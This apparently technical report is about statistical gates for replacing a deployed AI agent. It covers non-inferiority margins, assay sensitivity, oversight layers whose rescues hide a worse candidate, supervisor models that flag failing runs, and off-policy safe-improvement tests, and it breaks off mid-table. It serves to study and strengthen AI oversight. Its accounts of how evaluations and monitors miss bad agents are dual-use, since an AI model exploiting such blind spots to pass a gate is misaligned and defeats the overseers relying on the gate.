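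With two runs, the formula reduces to 1.4 times the gap between their scores. The published margins for SeqQA and BixBench-Verified-50 therefore both correspond to a gap of about one task. SeqQA has 600 tasks and BixBench-Verified-50 has 50, so the BixBench margin is twelve times as wide.

The formula also gives developers a reason to measure the incumbent less, because fewer runs produce a wider margin. If σ is 2 points, two runs give a margin of 4 points and eight runs give a margin of 2, although a lost point does the same harm in both cases. When a benchmark's scores vary very little between runs, the margin can be so small that almost nothing could meet it. Hou and colleagues included a version of the controller that never intervenes, leaving the agent to work as usual, and even that failed the test on SeqQA.

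The number 2.8 comes from power calculations, where it is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Multiplying it by a standard error gives the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. Hou and colleagues say they used this quantity as a margin. It reflects what an evaluation can detect, whereas a margin should reflect how large a loss the people relying on the agent can accept. A developer should choose the acceptable loss first, then use the noise to calculate how many tasks and runs the test needs.

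### Rare but severe failures

Suppose the incumbent completes 90% of its tasks and has never deleted a customer's database. The candidate completes 92% but deletes a database once in every 1,000 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the candidate would prevent 200 failures and delete about ten databases. Given enough test tasks, the candidate would pass a superiority test on completion. A narrower margin wouldn't help, because the deletions change the completion rate by only a tenth of a point.

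Severe failures therefore need a separate test. The EMA treats drug safety as a separate non-inferiority question, with a margin based on the acceptable increase in risk. The FDA's 2016 guidance does not cover safety. For a gate, the equivalent might be a limit of one deletion per 1,000 tasks, regardless of the candidate's average score.

Showing that a candidate meets such a limit takes a lot of testing. If it completes n tasks without a deletion, the upper confidence bound on its deletion rate is about 3.7/n, at the same 97.5% confidence as before. Even if the candidate deleted nothing in the 800 tasks of the earlier example, its deletion rate could still be as high as one in about 220 tasks. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,700 tasks without a deletion, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 370,000. Refusing any candidate that deletes a database during the test is therefore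 less strict than it sounds, because a candidate that does so once in 1,000 tasks would get through 800 tasks without a deletion 45% of the time.

Testing the agent in situations where it can do harm can reduce the number of test tasks needed. Suppose the agent has the access it needs to delete a database in only 1% of tasks. A limit of one deletion per 1,000 tasks overall then becomes a limit of one in ten within that group, and 36 tasks from the group without a deletion are enough to show that the agent meets it. This works only if the developer has correctly identified where the harm can happen.

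The oversight layer can block some harmful actions outright because they are easy to recognise. For example, it might forbid either agent from deleting a live database without a person's approval, much as a Simplex monitor rejects a dangerous command. Such a hard limit doesn't depend on estimating a rare event from a small sample. But it can't prevent harms that nobody anticipated, or that build up from many steps that each look harmless, so the gate still needs the statistical test for those.

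An average can also mask ordinary failures. When Hou and colleagues used a general language model as the decision model, the agent's score rose by 0.6 points on SeqQA and fell by 4.8 on another set of biology questions, seqqa2. The drop across both sets combined would be about 1.6 points, which could easily pass with a five-point margin. On seqqa2 alone, the interval ran from −7.2 to −2.5, and the losses were concentrated in two families of questions. A company that works mostly on those questions would want a separate margin for them.

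Hou and colleagues approve a retrained version of their decision model only if it loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy on any type of question, however much it gains on the others. Unlike their other margin, this cap doesn't grow with the noise. But it applies to observed accuracy, so a version whose true loss is slightly more than a point will often pass.

Adding margins doesn't raise the risk of a false approval if the candidate has to pass every test, and Chen and Pan rely on this when they require success on two benchmarks. But each added margin makes a good candidate less likely to pass. One with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. An oversight layer with several margins will need larger samples, or must reserve separate tests for the losses that matter most.

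## Whether the evaluation could have detected a worse agent

A candidate may pass because it is within the margin, or because the evaluation could not show how much worse it is. The ability to show such a difference is called *assay sensitivity*. It is a central idea in ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing what to compare a new drug with. The American edition, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The FDA's 2016 guidance adds that the trial must have been able to detect a difference of a specified size, which for a gate would naturally be the margin.

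### Why careless evaluations tend to pass

Most mistakes in running a trial make the two treatments look more alike. If patients forget their pills, or take another medicine with the same effect, a good drug and a bad one will produce similar results. These mistakes hurt a company in a superiority trial, where its drug has to beat the comparator, but help it in a non-inferiority trial, where the drug only has to be shown not to be much worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) concludes that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless".

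A successful superiority trial also proves its own assay sensitivity by finding a difference, as E10 points out, but a successful non-inferiority trial usually does not.

Errors that only add random variation widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show, so a developer has a reason to measure precisely. The non-inferiority test also removes the incentive to test on too few tasks, but a developer can still gain by testing on the wrong tasks or scoring them badly.

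### Effective drugs that failed to beat placebo

Competent trials sometimes miss real effects. In an example the FDA gives, the largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack, AMIS, found no effect, although the other trials all favoured aspirin. Only a few of the more than 30 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack showed a significant improvement in survival or another cardiovascular benefit. In depression, anxiety and pain, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo.

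If someone had presented the placebo in AMIS as a new drug, the trial would have given no evidence that it was worse than aspirin. US regulations have therefore required since 1985 that the report of a trial comparing a new drug with an existing one assess whether the trial could have detected a difference between them. According to the regulations, similar results can mean that "both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

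### Historical evidence and constancy

A trial that compares a new drug only with the existing one cannot establish its assay sensitivity from its own data. It relies on historical evidence that similar trials regularly showed the existing drug to be better than placebo, and on *constancy*, the assumption that this advantage still holds in the new trial. M1, the upper limit on the margin, depends on both.

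The new trial can't check the historical evidence, which comes from other trials, or constancy, which concerns the gap between the existing drug and a placebo that nobody in the new trial received. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, call constancy "a very strong assumption". In their experience as consultants, doubts about it sometimes ended the discussion of a margin. They add that no amount of historical data guarantees that the next trial will have assay sensitivity.

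E10 advises that if the existing antibiotic cures unusually many or few patients in the trial, conditions may have changed in some important way. A normal cure rate is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many patients would have recovered without treatment.

Constancy can fail because other treatments improve. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added other drugs, and the FDA says it is unknown whether the old benefit would still appear in patients taking them. The agency also says that in trials of heart treatments, the proportion of events prevented has been steadier than the percentage-point difference in event rates.

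An old margin can become dangerous when the tasks get easier, even if the agents behave as before. In the earlier example of server alerts, doing nothing left 35% of problems unresolved and the incumbent left 10%, an advantage of 25 points, and the margin was 10 points. Suppose the alerts become milder, so that doing nothing leaves only 7% unresolved. If the incumbent still prevents the same proportion of failures, it leaves 2%, and its advantage shrinks to 5 points, half the margin. With 800 tasks per agent and the old margin, a candidate that did nothing would pass almost every time.

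### What blunts an agent evaluation

E10 lists six faults that can shrink the difference between treatments, including enrolling patients who would have improved anyway or who respond poorly to the drug. The list is about trials in patients, so applying it to agents is an analogy, though a close one.

Tasks that almost any agent can complete are like patients who would recover anyway. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs of a security evaluation task, although one took 4.7 turns on average and the other 10.4. Eighteen successes out of 18 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Although completion rates did not separate the best two agents, they did separate them from the weaker GPT-4o, which completed only 61% of its runs.

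Tasks can also be too hard to reveal a worse agent. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of seven stages. At the standard pass mark, the agent failed two stages every time, passed four every time and had mixed results on one. If that agent were the incumbent, the two stages it always failed could not reveal a worse candidate, and the four it always passed could do so only if they were hard enough for the candidate to fail.

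A test set can include very easy and very hard tasks if the real work contains them in the same proportion. But it can fail to detect a worse agent if it has too few of the situations where the agents differ. Suppose both agents complete 95% of routine tasks, but the candidate completes only 40% of unusual tasks and the incumbent completes 70%. If a fifth of the real work is unusual, the candidate is six points worse overall and should fail a test with a five-point margin. If only a twentieth of the test tasks are unusual, the expected gap on the test is 1.5 points, and with 800 tasks per agent the candidate passes nearly four times in five.

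Scoring can hide a loss even when the tasks are right. *AuditKIT* (2026), a library for evaluating models and agents, reports a case in which changing how answers were extracted changed the ranking of models, even though their responses stayed the same. In another case, search systems tied on hit rate, a coarse measure, but differed on other measures.

Random scoring mistakes shrink the gap in a predictable way. If a scorer passes a share f of failed tasks and fails a share g of completed ones, whichever agent did them, then

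expected observed difference = (1 − f − g) × true difference

With both shares at 25%, a loss of eight points looks like a loss of four, which is inside the margin. On 800 tasks per agent, the extra noise keeps the interval wide and the candidate passes about 6% of the time. On 5,000 tasks it passes about 19% of the time, because the larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number. (A scorer that is too generous to one agent in particular causes a different problem, which grows with repeated approvals.)

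### When the incumbent rescues the candidate

An oversight layer that stays active during the test can also hide a bad candidate. Suppose the candidate completes 82% of tasks on its own, eight points fewer than the incumbent. The test uses live work, so the oversight layer is cautious and hands 80% of the candidate's episodes to the incumbent. If it picks them at random, the completion rate credited to the candidate is

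0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 82% = 88.4%

The gap is now 1.6 points instead of eight. In the running example, with 800 tasks per agent and a five-point margin, this candidate passes 59% of the time. Without the rescues, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time. More testing makes the result worse here too, since the candidate passes 93% of the time with 2,000 tasks per agent.

If the oversight layer keeps handing over 80% of episodes after approval, 88.4% is an accurate forecast for the two agents together. But if approval means removing the incumbent, completion will drop to 82%.

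Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme version of this dilution, in which a trial's randomisation goes so wrong that half the patients in each group receive the new drug and half the old one. The two groups should then do equally well however bad the new drug is, so it would very probably pass the non-inferiority test.

A milder form of the problem occurs in real trials whenever patients switch or stop treatment. An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts all patients in the group to which the trial assigned them, whatever they took. A *per-protocol* analysis counts only those who followed their assigned treatment. Switching shrinks the difference between the groups, so intention-to-treat is cautious in a superiority trial but can be lenient in a non-inferiority trial. Per-protocol analysis avoids this shrinkage, but patients who stay on a treatment may differ from those who give it up.

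Both analyses can lead to wrong gate decisions, because oversight layers usually intervene when something looks wrong rather than at random. Suppose the oversight layer intervenes in half of the episodes that the same candidate would have failed, which is 9% of all its episodes, and the incumbent completes 60% of the episodes it takes over. The table shows three ways to count these episodes, again with 800 tasks per agent.

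| How the rescued episodes count | Candidate's completion rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| By their final outcome (intention-to-treat) | 87.4% | 33% |
| Left out (per-protocol) | 90.1% | 92% |
| As failures of the candidate | 82.0% | under 0.1% |

Leaving out the rescued episodes gives the worst estimate of the completion rate because it removes exactly the candidate's failures. Counting them as failures gives the right rate, since they would all have failed. E10 describes a similar rule for trials with early escape, where patients who get worse leave their assigned treatment and the need to change counts as an outcome. For an agent, this rule understates the completion rate if the oversight layer also interrupts episodes that would have succeeded, so the developer needs to know how often that happens.

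Statisticians disagree about which analysis should be the primary one in a non-inferiority drug trial. Many favour per-protocol, but Schumi and Wittes prefer intention-to-treat and argue that the way to deal with sloppiness is to run a better trial. They report that American and European regulators want to see both analyses. For patients who drop out, the FDA suggests, as one possible correction, filling in the missing results as if the new drug were inferior. A gate could treat runs that crash or time out in a similar way.

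### Adding a third arm

The most direct check is to run the null policy as a third arm. In medicine, D'Agostino and colleagues regard the three-arm trial as the ideal, because comparing the existing drug with placebo tests assay sensitivity inside the trial. With V for a policy's value, the analogous hypotheses for a gate are:

| Question | H₀ | H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluation show a known difference? | V(incumbent) − V(null) ≤ K | V(incumbent) − V(null) > K |
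| Is the candidate better than the null policy? | V(candidate) − V(null) ≤ 0 | V(candidate) − V(null) > 0 |
| Is the candidate's loss within the margin? | V(candidate) − V(incumbent) ≤ −M | V(candidate) − V(incumbent) > −M |

The candidate takes over only if the data reject all three null hypotheses.

K is the smallest advantage that the incumbent must show over the null policy. A trial that tests only whether the existing drug beats placebo sets K at zero, which can be far too low. In the server example, the null policy normally resolves 65% of problems, but it will appear to resolve 85% if the oversight layer also hands 80% of its episodes to the incumbent. With 800 tasks per agent, the incumbent's expected lead is then five points, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 8.2. The evaluation would pass with K at zero, even though M1 was 20 points and a lead of five shows that something has removed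 most of the difference. The FDA's definition of assay sensitivity requires a difference of at least M1, so K should be 20 points here.

A large gap between the incumbent and the null policy doesn't prove that the evaluation can detect smaller differences. A test full of easy tasks may detect an agent that does nothing and still miss one that makes occasional mistakes.

### Graded degradation and planted faults

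A developer can find the smallest loss that the evaluation can detect by weakening the incumbent by known amounts, for example by letting the null policy handle a random share q of its tasks. In the server example, the weakened incumbent loses q × 25 points, which is five points at a 20% share and eight at 32%. The medical counterpart is a trial that compares several doses of one drug. The table shows how often each weakened copy would pass the five-point test with 800 tasks per agent.

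| True loss, in points | Passes with no rescues | Passes with 80% of episodes rescued at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 74% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 59% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 2.5% |

With rescues, the gate is only as strict about a 25-point loss as it normally is about a five-point loss. In this example, an agent that did nothing would lose 25 points.

A developer can discover this by comparing the loss that was built in with the loss that the evaluation measured, without repeating the whole evaluation thousands of times. Large losses are best for this, because a random error of about three points matters less when the true loss is 25 than when it is five. The developer should also put an unaltered copy of the incumbent through the gate, since a gate that often refuses it is too strict, as with the inactive controller that failed Hou and colleagues' test.

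Random handovers don't resemble most real mistakes, so developers can also plant specific faults. They might make a refund agent skip its ownership check in one case out of ten and see whether its score falls. Software engineers call this mutation testing when they insert known bugs in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool that tests whether new versions of agents have got worse, includes mutation testing.

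The technique comes from software, but E10 recommends a similar one for drug side effects. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm should ordinarily include another drug that does, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the trial could have detected the harm. For an agent that might delete databases, the equivalent is a version that deletes test databases on purpose. If the scorer misses those deletions, a clean record for the candidate is very weak evidence that it is safe. A scorer that finds every planted fault may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

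### What a deliberately weak agent costs

The third arm's failures may harm someone. If the null policy handled 200 live server alerts, it would leave about 50 more problems unresolved than the incumbent would. E10 says that a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment prevents death or irreversible injury, and the same reasoning rules out leaving a hospital's servers unattended for a test.

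The guideline describes ways to reduce the harm, and some of them suit agents. The placebo group can be smaller than the others. Patients can also receive the placebo only for a short period at the start, or stop taking it as soon as they get worse. Similarly, a gate could give the null policy a few low-risk tasks and let the incumbent take over as soon as a problem appears, counting each takeover as a failure. These designs mostly detect short-term differences, so they could miss an agent whose mistakes build up over weeks.

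Running the weak policy on test copies of the tasks avoids the harm, but applying the result to live work requires also assuming that the result would be the same there.

### Can a supervisor tell failing runs from successful ones?

The oversight layer needs the same kind of check, since a supervisor that intervenes on every run will catch every failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated back office where worker agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A supervisor model follows a recorded run and sees each irreversible action before it happens. It can replace only one action per run, and it is not told whether the run failed.

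To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the simulation to the moment before the action, apply the replacement and let the worker continue five times. They then do the same with the worker's original action, which they call a paired placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Without the placebo, a supervisor would get credit when workers recover by themselves, which they often do. When Canale and Soulis replayed original actions at random steps of failed runs, the workers went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

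They also removed runs with unstable outcomes. They kept a failed run only if the worker succeeded in at most 20% of replays from its first irreversible action, and a successful run only if it succeeded in at least 80%. Of 143 runs, 103 remained. To check the scoring program, they ran it on 720 tasks with a solver that knew the answers and a policy that did nothing. The solver passed every task and the do-nothing policy failed every one. The supervisors then received 62 failed and 25 successful runs.

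| Supervisor | Intervened on failing runs | Intervened on successful runs | Gain in success on failing runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 |

All five supervisors could tell failing runs from successful ones. They barely differ in how often they intervened on failing runs, because all of them are near the maximum. They do differ in how much they increased success, which shows that noticing a failing run is easier than fixing it. The false alarm rates are uncertain because there were only 25 successful runs. Three false alarms in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

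The supervisors might have relied on recognising the worker instead of judging its work. All the failing runs came from three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 successful ones came from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor that recognised Qwen's style and intervened on every other worker would have caught all 62 failures, with only seven false alarms.

Canale and Soulis tested this by adding six successful runs from the weaker workers, which four of the supervisors judged. A supervisor using the shortcut would raise most of its false alarms on the weaker workers' successes. Instead, the supervisors intervened less often on those runs (5 of 59 judgements, or 8%) than on Qwen's successes (16 of 90, or 18%). This is good evidence against the shortcut, although the 59 judgements cover only 13 different runs. A stronger test would use equal numbers of failures and successes from each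 worker, but Canale and Soulis say this would be costly because weak workers rarely succeed reliably.

They borrow the placebo from medicine but not the term assay sensitivity, so applying that term to their checks is an analogy. One of their pilot experiments shows how an agent evaluation can lose sensitivity as agents improve. Twenty tasks had produced 21 stable failures with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the worker. With Qwen, 210 attempts at 70 tasks, including those 20, produced none.

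## Testing a new policy on the incumbent's logged data

The tests described so far require the candidate to act, which takes time and can do harm on live work. A developer can often learn something about the candidate before it acts by using the incumbent's log, especially if the log records how likely the incumbent was to take each action.

### Reweighting the log

Suppose that for one kind of server alert the incumbent restarts the server 80% of the time and undoes the latest software update 20% of the time. In its log of 1,000 alerts, 800 restarts fixed 640 problems and 200 undone updates fixed 190, so the incumbent resolved 83% of the alerts. A candidate would restart the server 40% of the time and undo the update 60% of the time.

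*Importance sampling* estimates the candidate's success rate before it has handled any alerts. It weights each logged result by the candidate's probability of taking the logged action divided by the incumbent's. A restart gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and an undone update gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The log has 640 successes from restarts and 190 from undoing updates, so the estimate is (640 × 0.5 + 190 × 3)/1,000, or 89%.

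When a task takes several actions, the ratios multiply. For one episode, meaning one logged run of a task, with score R and T steps,

estimate = R × [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the candidate's probability of taking action a in situation s, and π₀(a|s) is the incumbent's. The developer averages this over all the episodes in the log.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many possible logs equals the candidate's true value. The probability of an episode depends partly on the agent's choices and partly on how the world responds. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever agent takes it, so that part cancels, and the weight equals the episode's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the incumbent. Writing P and P₀ for those two probabilities, the expected estimate is

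Σ P₀(episode) × R × P(episode)/P₀(episode) = Σ P(episode) × R

and the right-hand side is the candidate's value. Nobody needs a model of how servers behave.

### How the weights grow

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single log. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate chooses the first with probability 75%. Each step multiplies the episode's weight by 1.5 or 0.5. A ten-step episode in which the incumbent took the first action every time gets a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Only about one in 1,024 logged episodes would follow this pattern, but 5.6% of the candidate's episodes would, so the estimate depends heavily on a few records.

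The table shows how quickly this gets worse. The last column uses a standard approximation, the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight.

| Steps per episode | Largest weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 115 |
| 50 | 638 million | less than 1 |

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran into the same problem in mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They had 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, with scores between 0 and 1. The average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a classical way to get a lower bound, subtracts a margin from the average that grows in proportion to the largest possible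 value. The resulting lower bound on the candidate's value was −5,831,000, which is useless because no score can be below zero.

To fix this, they lowered every weighted score above a threshold to that threshold. This can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the true value. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold, about 100, and the rest to compute the bound. The bound was 0.154, close enough to the average to be useful.

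### High-confidence policy improvement

A bound like this tests one given candidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built it into a procedure that also finds the candidate:

1. The developer sets a floor, usually an estimate of the incumbent's value, and an error limit such as 5%.
2. The program puts a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
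3. On the training set, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated value among those it expects to pass the test.
4. On the test set, it computes a lower bound for that one policy. If the bound reaches the floor, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays.

The split is there because a search favours policies that scored well in the data by chance. If a program tested 20 equally unacceptable policies on independent data, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Testing a single policy on data not used to choose it keeps the chance of passing an unacceptable policy at 5%.

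When the training set is small, the search may also find a policy that looks excellent on that set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore blend the candidate with the incumbent. In an equal blend, an action that the incumbent takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%, depending on the candidate. The program chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a policy on part of the training set and checking it on the rest.

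Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that the floor is an estimate of the incumbent's value, and that the procedure ignores the uncertainty in this estimate. If the estimate is too low, a candidate worse than the incumbent can clear the floor. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) requires the candidate's lower bound to exceed the incumbent's upper bound, with half the error limit for each bound. *CSPI-MT* estimates the difference between the two policies directly, which is usually more precise.

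### Three ways to compute the bound

The 2015 procedure can use any of three kinds of bound. The first is a concentration inequality, such as the truncated one above, which holds for any distribution of weighted scores but has to allow for the worst case. The second comes from Student's t-test, which assumes the average score is roughly normally distributed. The third comes from the bootstrap, the redrawing method Wu and Lim used. Thomas and colleagues call the procedure safe with the first bound but only "semi-safe" with the other two, because those two rely on assumptions that are reasonable but usually false.

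They compared the concentration bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on artificial data from a skewed distribution, with 20 to 2,000 samples and an error limit of 5%. In 100,000 trials, the concentration bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. This was a fairly easy test, because extreme values in that distribution are mild compared with weights that could reach billions.

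The original experiments used small problems: a four-by-four grid, mountain car, and an advertising simulator built from a large company's data. In mountain car, no change passed the test based on the concentration bound with 50 episodes, but improvements could pass with 900, or with 400 when the program blended policies. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the procedure repeatedly, adding data from each newly approved policy to the log. With the bootstrap, this version found improvements after as few as 50 episodes. It approved a policy below the floor in fewer than 0.6% of cases in mountain car, and never in the other two problems. But the 5% limit applies to each round separately. The original paper gave the limit over any number of rounds as twice the error for one round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML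 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to the error for one round times the number of rounds, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds at 5%.

### Constraints on other kinds of harm

A candidate can raise the average score and still cause more of some particular harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed a more general scheme, the Seldonian framework. Its name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

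Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and δ is the error limit. There can be several such constraints, each with its own limit. The algorithm again chooses a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on the other, and may return no solution.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes high-confidence policy improvement as the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a drop in the main score. The paper tests the general version, a Seldonian algorithm, on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase low blood sugar, which can be fatal. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though its score included a penalty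 for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data.

A gate could use the same method to test separately whether a candidate deletes more databases than the incumbent. The user has to think of the harm first, because the framework does not address behaviour that nobody considered.

### Actions missing from the log

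Logged data may not be enough to test a constraint on deletions. If the incumbent never takes the kind of action that can delete a database, its log contains no evidence of how often that action would delete one. The log has *coverage* of a candidate if the incumbent had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, in every situation where the candidate might take it.

Actions the incumbent never takes contribute nothing to the estimate. Suppose a candidate would resolve 95% of alerts, but for a tenth of them it would move the work to another server, which the incumbent never does. The expected estimate is then 85.5%. When scores can't be negative, missing actions can only lower the estimate, and Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds. Missing actions can therefore cause the gate to reject a good candidate, but not to approve a bad one.

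The error is more dangerous if the developer is counting harms. Suppose one in 20 of those moves deletes a database. The candidate's true deletion rate is 0.5%, but the log gives an estimate of zero. A gate can avoid this by scoring each episode 1 if nothing was deleted and 0 otherwise, so that missing episodes count as deletions. The developer can also check the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it would be about 0.9, because the log covers only 90% of what the candidate would do.

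Coverage often fails completely, because many working systems always take the same action in the same situation. The developer can use their logs to test only a candidate that takes those same actions. The developer can fix this by having the incumbent choose at random among acceptable actions some of the time. An action that it takes 5% of the time can get a weight of up to 20, so the log will need to be large. Random choice doesn't help with actions that are too dangerous to try, which need a test copy of the system. Another approach, SPIBB, keeps the incumbent's behaviour wherever the log has too little data.

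### Unknown logging probabilities

The weights also require the incumbent's probability of taking each logged action. If nobody recorded these, the developer can estimate them from the log, but mistakes in the estimates will bias the weights. For a choice between two actions, Sawarni and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimator, which adds a model that predicts results. For each record, the estimated result of an action is

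predicted result + (1/p) × (observed result − predicted result)

where p is the estimated probability of that action. The second term applies only if the incumbent actually took the action. If the predictions are right, that term averages to zero. If the probabilities are right, it cancels the errors in the predictions on average. The remaining bias is roughly the product of the two errors, so if both are off by a tenth, the estimate is off by about a hundredth.

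This doesn't help if the incumbent's choices depended on something the log leaves out. Suppose an engineer told the incumbent to undo an update only after a phone call confirmed that the update was to blame. Undoing updates would look very effective in the log, but a candidate that gets no such calls would do worse. Sawarni and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, as do Cho and colleagues.

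### Whether the tests are too weak

The main practical objection to these methods is that they hardly ever approve anything. Cho and colleagues support this objection with a comparison in which a 2015-style test with a concentration bound approved no candidates, although at least half were better than the incumbent. That result overstates the problem because they used Hoeffding's inequality instead of the truncated bound that Thomas and colleagues had designed to replace it. But the t-test version also missed many improvements.

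Suppose a company handles 1,000 alerts by choosing at random between two fixes, and uses the log to compare a candidate with an incumbent that always uses the first fix. The second fix resolves 90% of all alerts. The first also resolves 90% of routine alerts, but only 65% of the unusual ones, which are a fifth of the total. A candidate that uses the second fix on unusual alerts is therefore five percentage points better overall, whatever it does with the routine ones. The table shows how often such a candidate passes a test that requires the 95% lower confidence bound on its improvement to be above zero.

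| Method | Candidate uses the second fix on all alerts | Candidate uses it only on unusual alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 21% | 64% |
| Doubly robust, with accurate predictions | 78% | over 99% |

Where the two policies agree, the difference between them is zero and adds no noise, so changing the fix on routine alerts adds noise and gains nothing. Good predictions help because the test then has to average out only what the model can't predict in each result. With Hoeffding's inequality, the candidate would need an observed lead of more than 15 points.

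*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) was an early response to the objection. Its first method combined the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. This needed far less data than importance sampling, but an estimate that relies only on the model can be biased if the model is wrong. Its second method used the model only to reduce the noise in importance sampling, much as in the table. Cho and colleagues also use a doubly robust estimate, for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

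The 2015 procedure uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate, and this choice is unreliable if the data are noisy. CSPI-MT starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others that could bring larger gains, as long as all of them still look likely to pass. It then tests them together, using bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability. Because the results of neighbouring cutoffs are strongly correlated, this needs a smaller correction than the same number of unrelated tests would.

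Cho and colleagues tried this on synthetic data and on a French trial in which 33,797 unemployed people received job counselling from a public or private provider. The policy chose the provider by age. With a 5% error limit, their methods approved changes more than twice as often as the t-test version on two synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the job data. The synthetic problems were favourable because the prediction model had exactly the right form.

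In an experiment where no candidate could beat the incumbent, adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a false approval more than 80% of the time. Every method with a test stayed within its error limit, so the extra approvals did not come from a looser standard.

Sawarni and colleagues' method gains statistical power largely by changing fewer of the incumbent's decisions. It finds a set of policies that do almost equally well on the training data. Where these policies disagree, it abstains and lets the incumbent act. A bonus for abstaining controls how often this happens, and trying five bonus levels produces up to five candidate policies. The method tests each at the 1% significance level instead of 5%, so the total chance of a false approval is at most about 5%, and it returns the first that passes.

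In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the false approval rate was at most 5%. With 1,000 records or more, the method approved real improvements more often than both versions of the 2015 procedure. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than choosing the policy with the highest estimated value and testing that one. Splitting a small log and correcting for five tests probably leaves too little evidence for any single test.

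### Choosing the best of N answers

Language models are harder to test this way because the companies that offer them often don't reveal the probability of a whole answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that doesn't need these probabilities for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. The incumbent is the model with N = 1. Increasing N raises the score of the chosen answer, but if the scoring program is flawed, the answers may get worse.

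The weight of a logged answer depends only on its rank. If a share F of the model's answers to the same question would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

N × F^(N−1)

With N = 8, an answer that beats 99% of the others has a weight of about 7.5, and one that beats half of them has a weight of about 0.06. The developer can estimate F, the share of answers that a given answer beats, by sampling more answers and doesn't need to know their probabilities. Best-of-N always satisfies coverage because it only picks answers that the model could already have given.

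Their no-harm rule computes lower bounds on the improvement over the incumbent for all values of N at once. It picks the N with the highest bound, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. They tested it on 3,973 logged questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one graded answer per question. In the hardest case, a weak scoring program picked answers from the model Qwen3.5-4B, and any increase in N lowered accuracy. The table shows how often each rule chose a harmful N in 100 repetitions.

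| Estimate | Pick the highest estimated value | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
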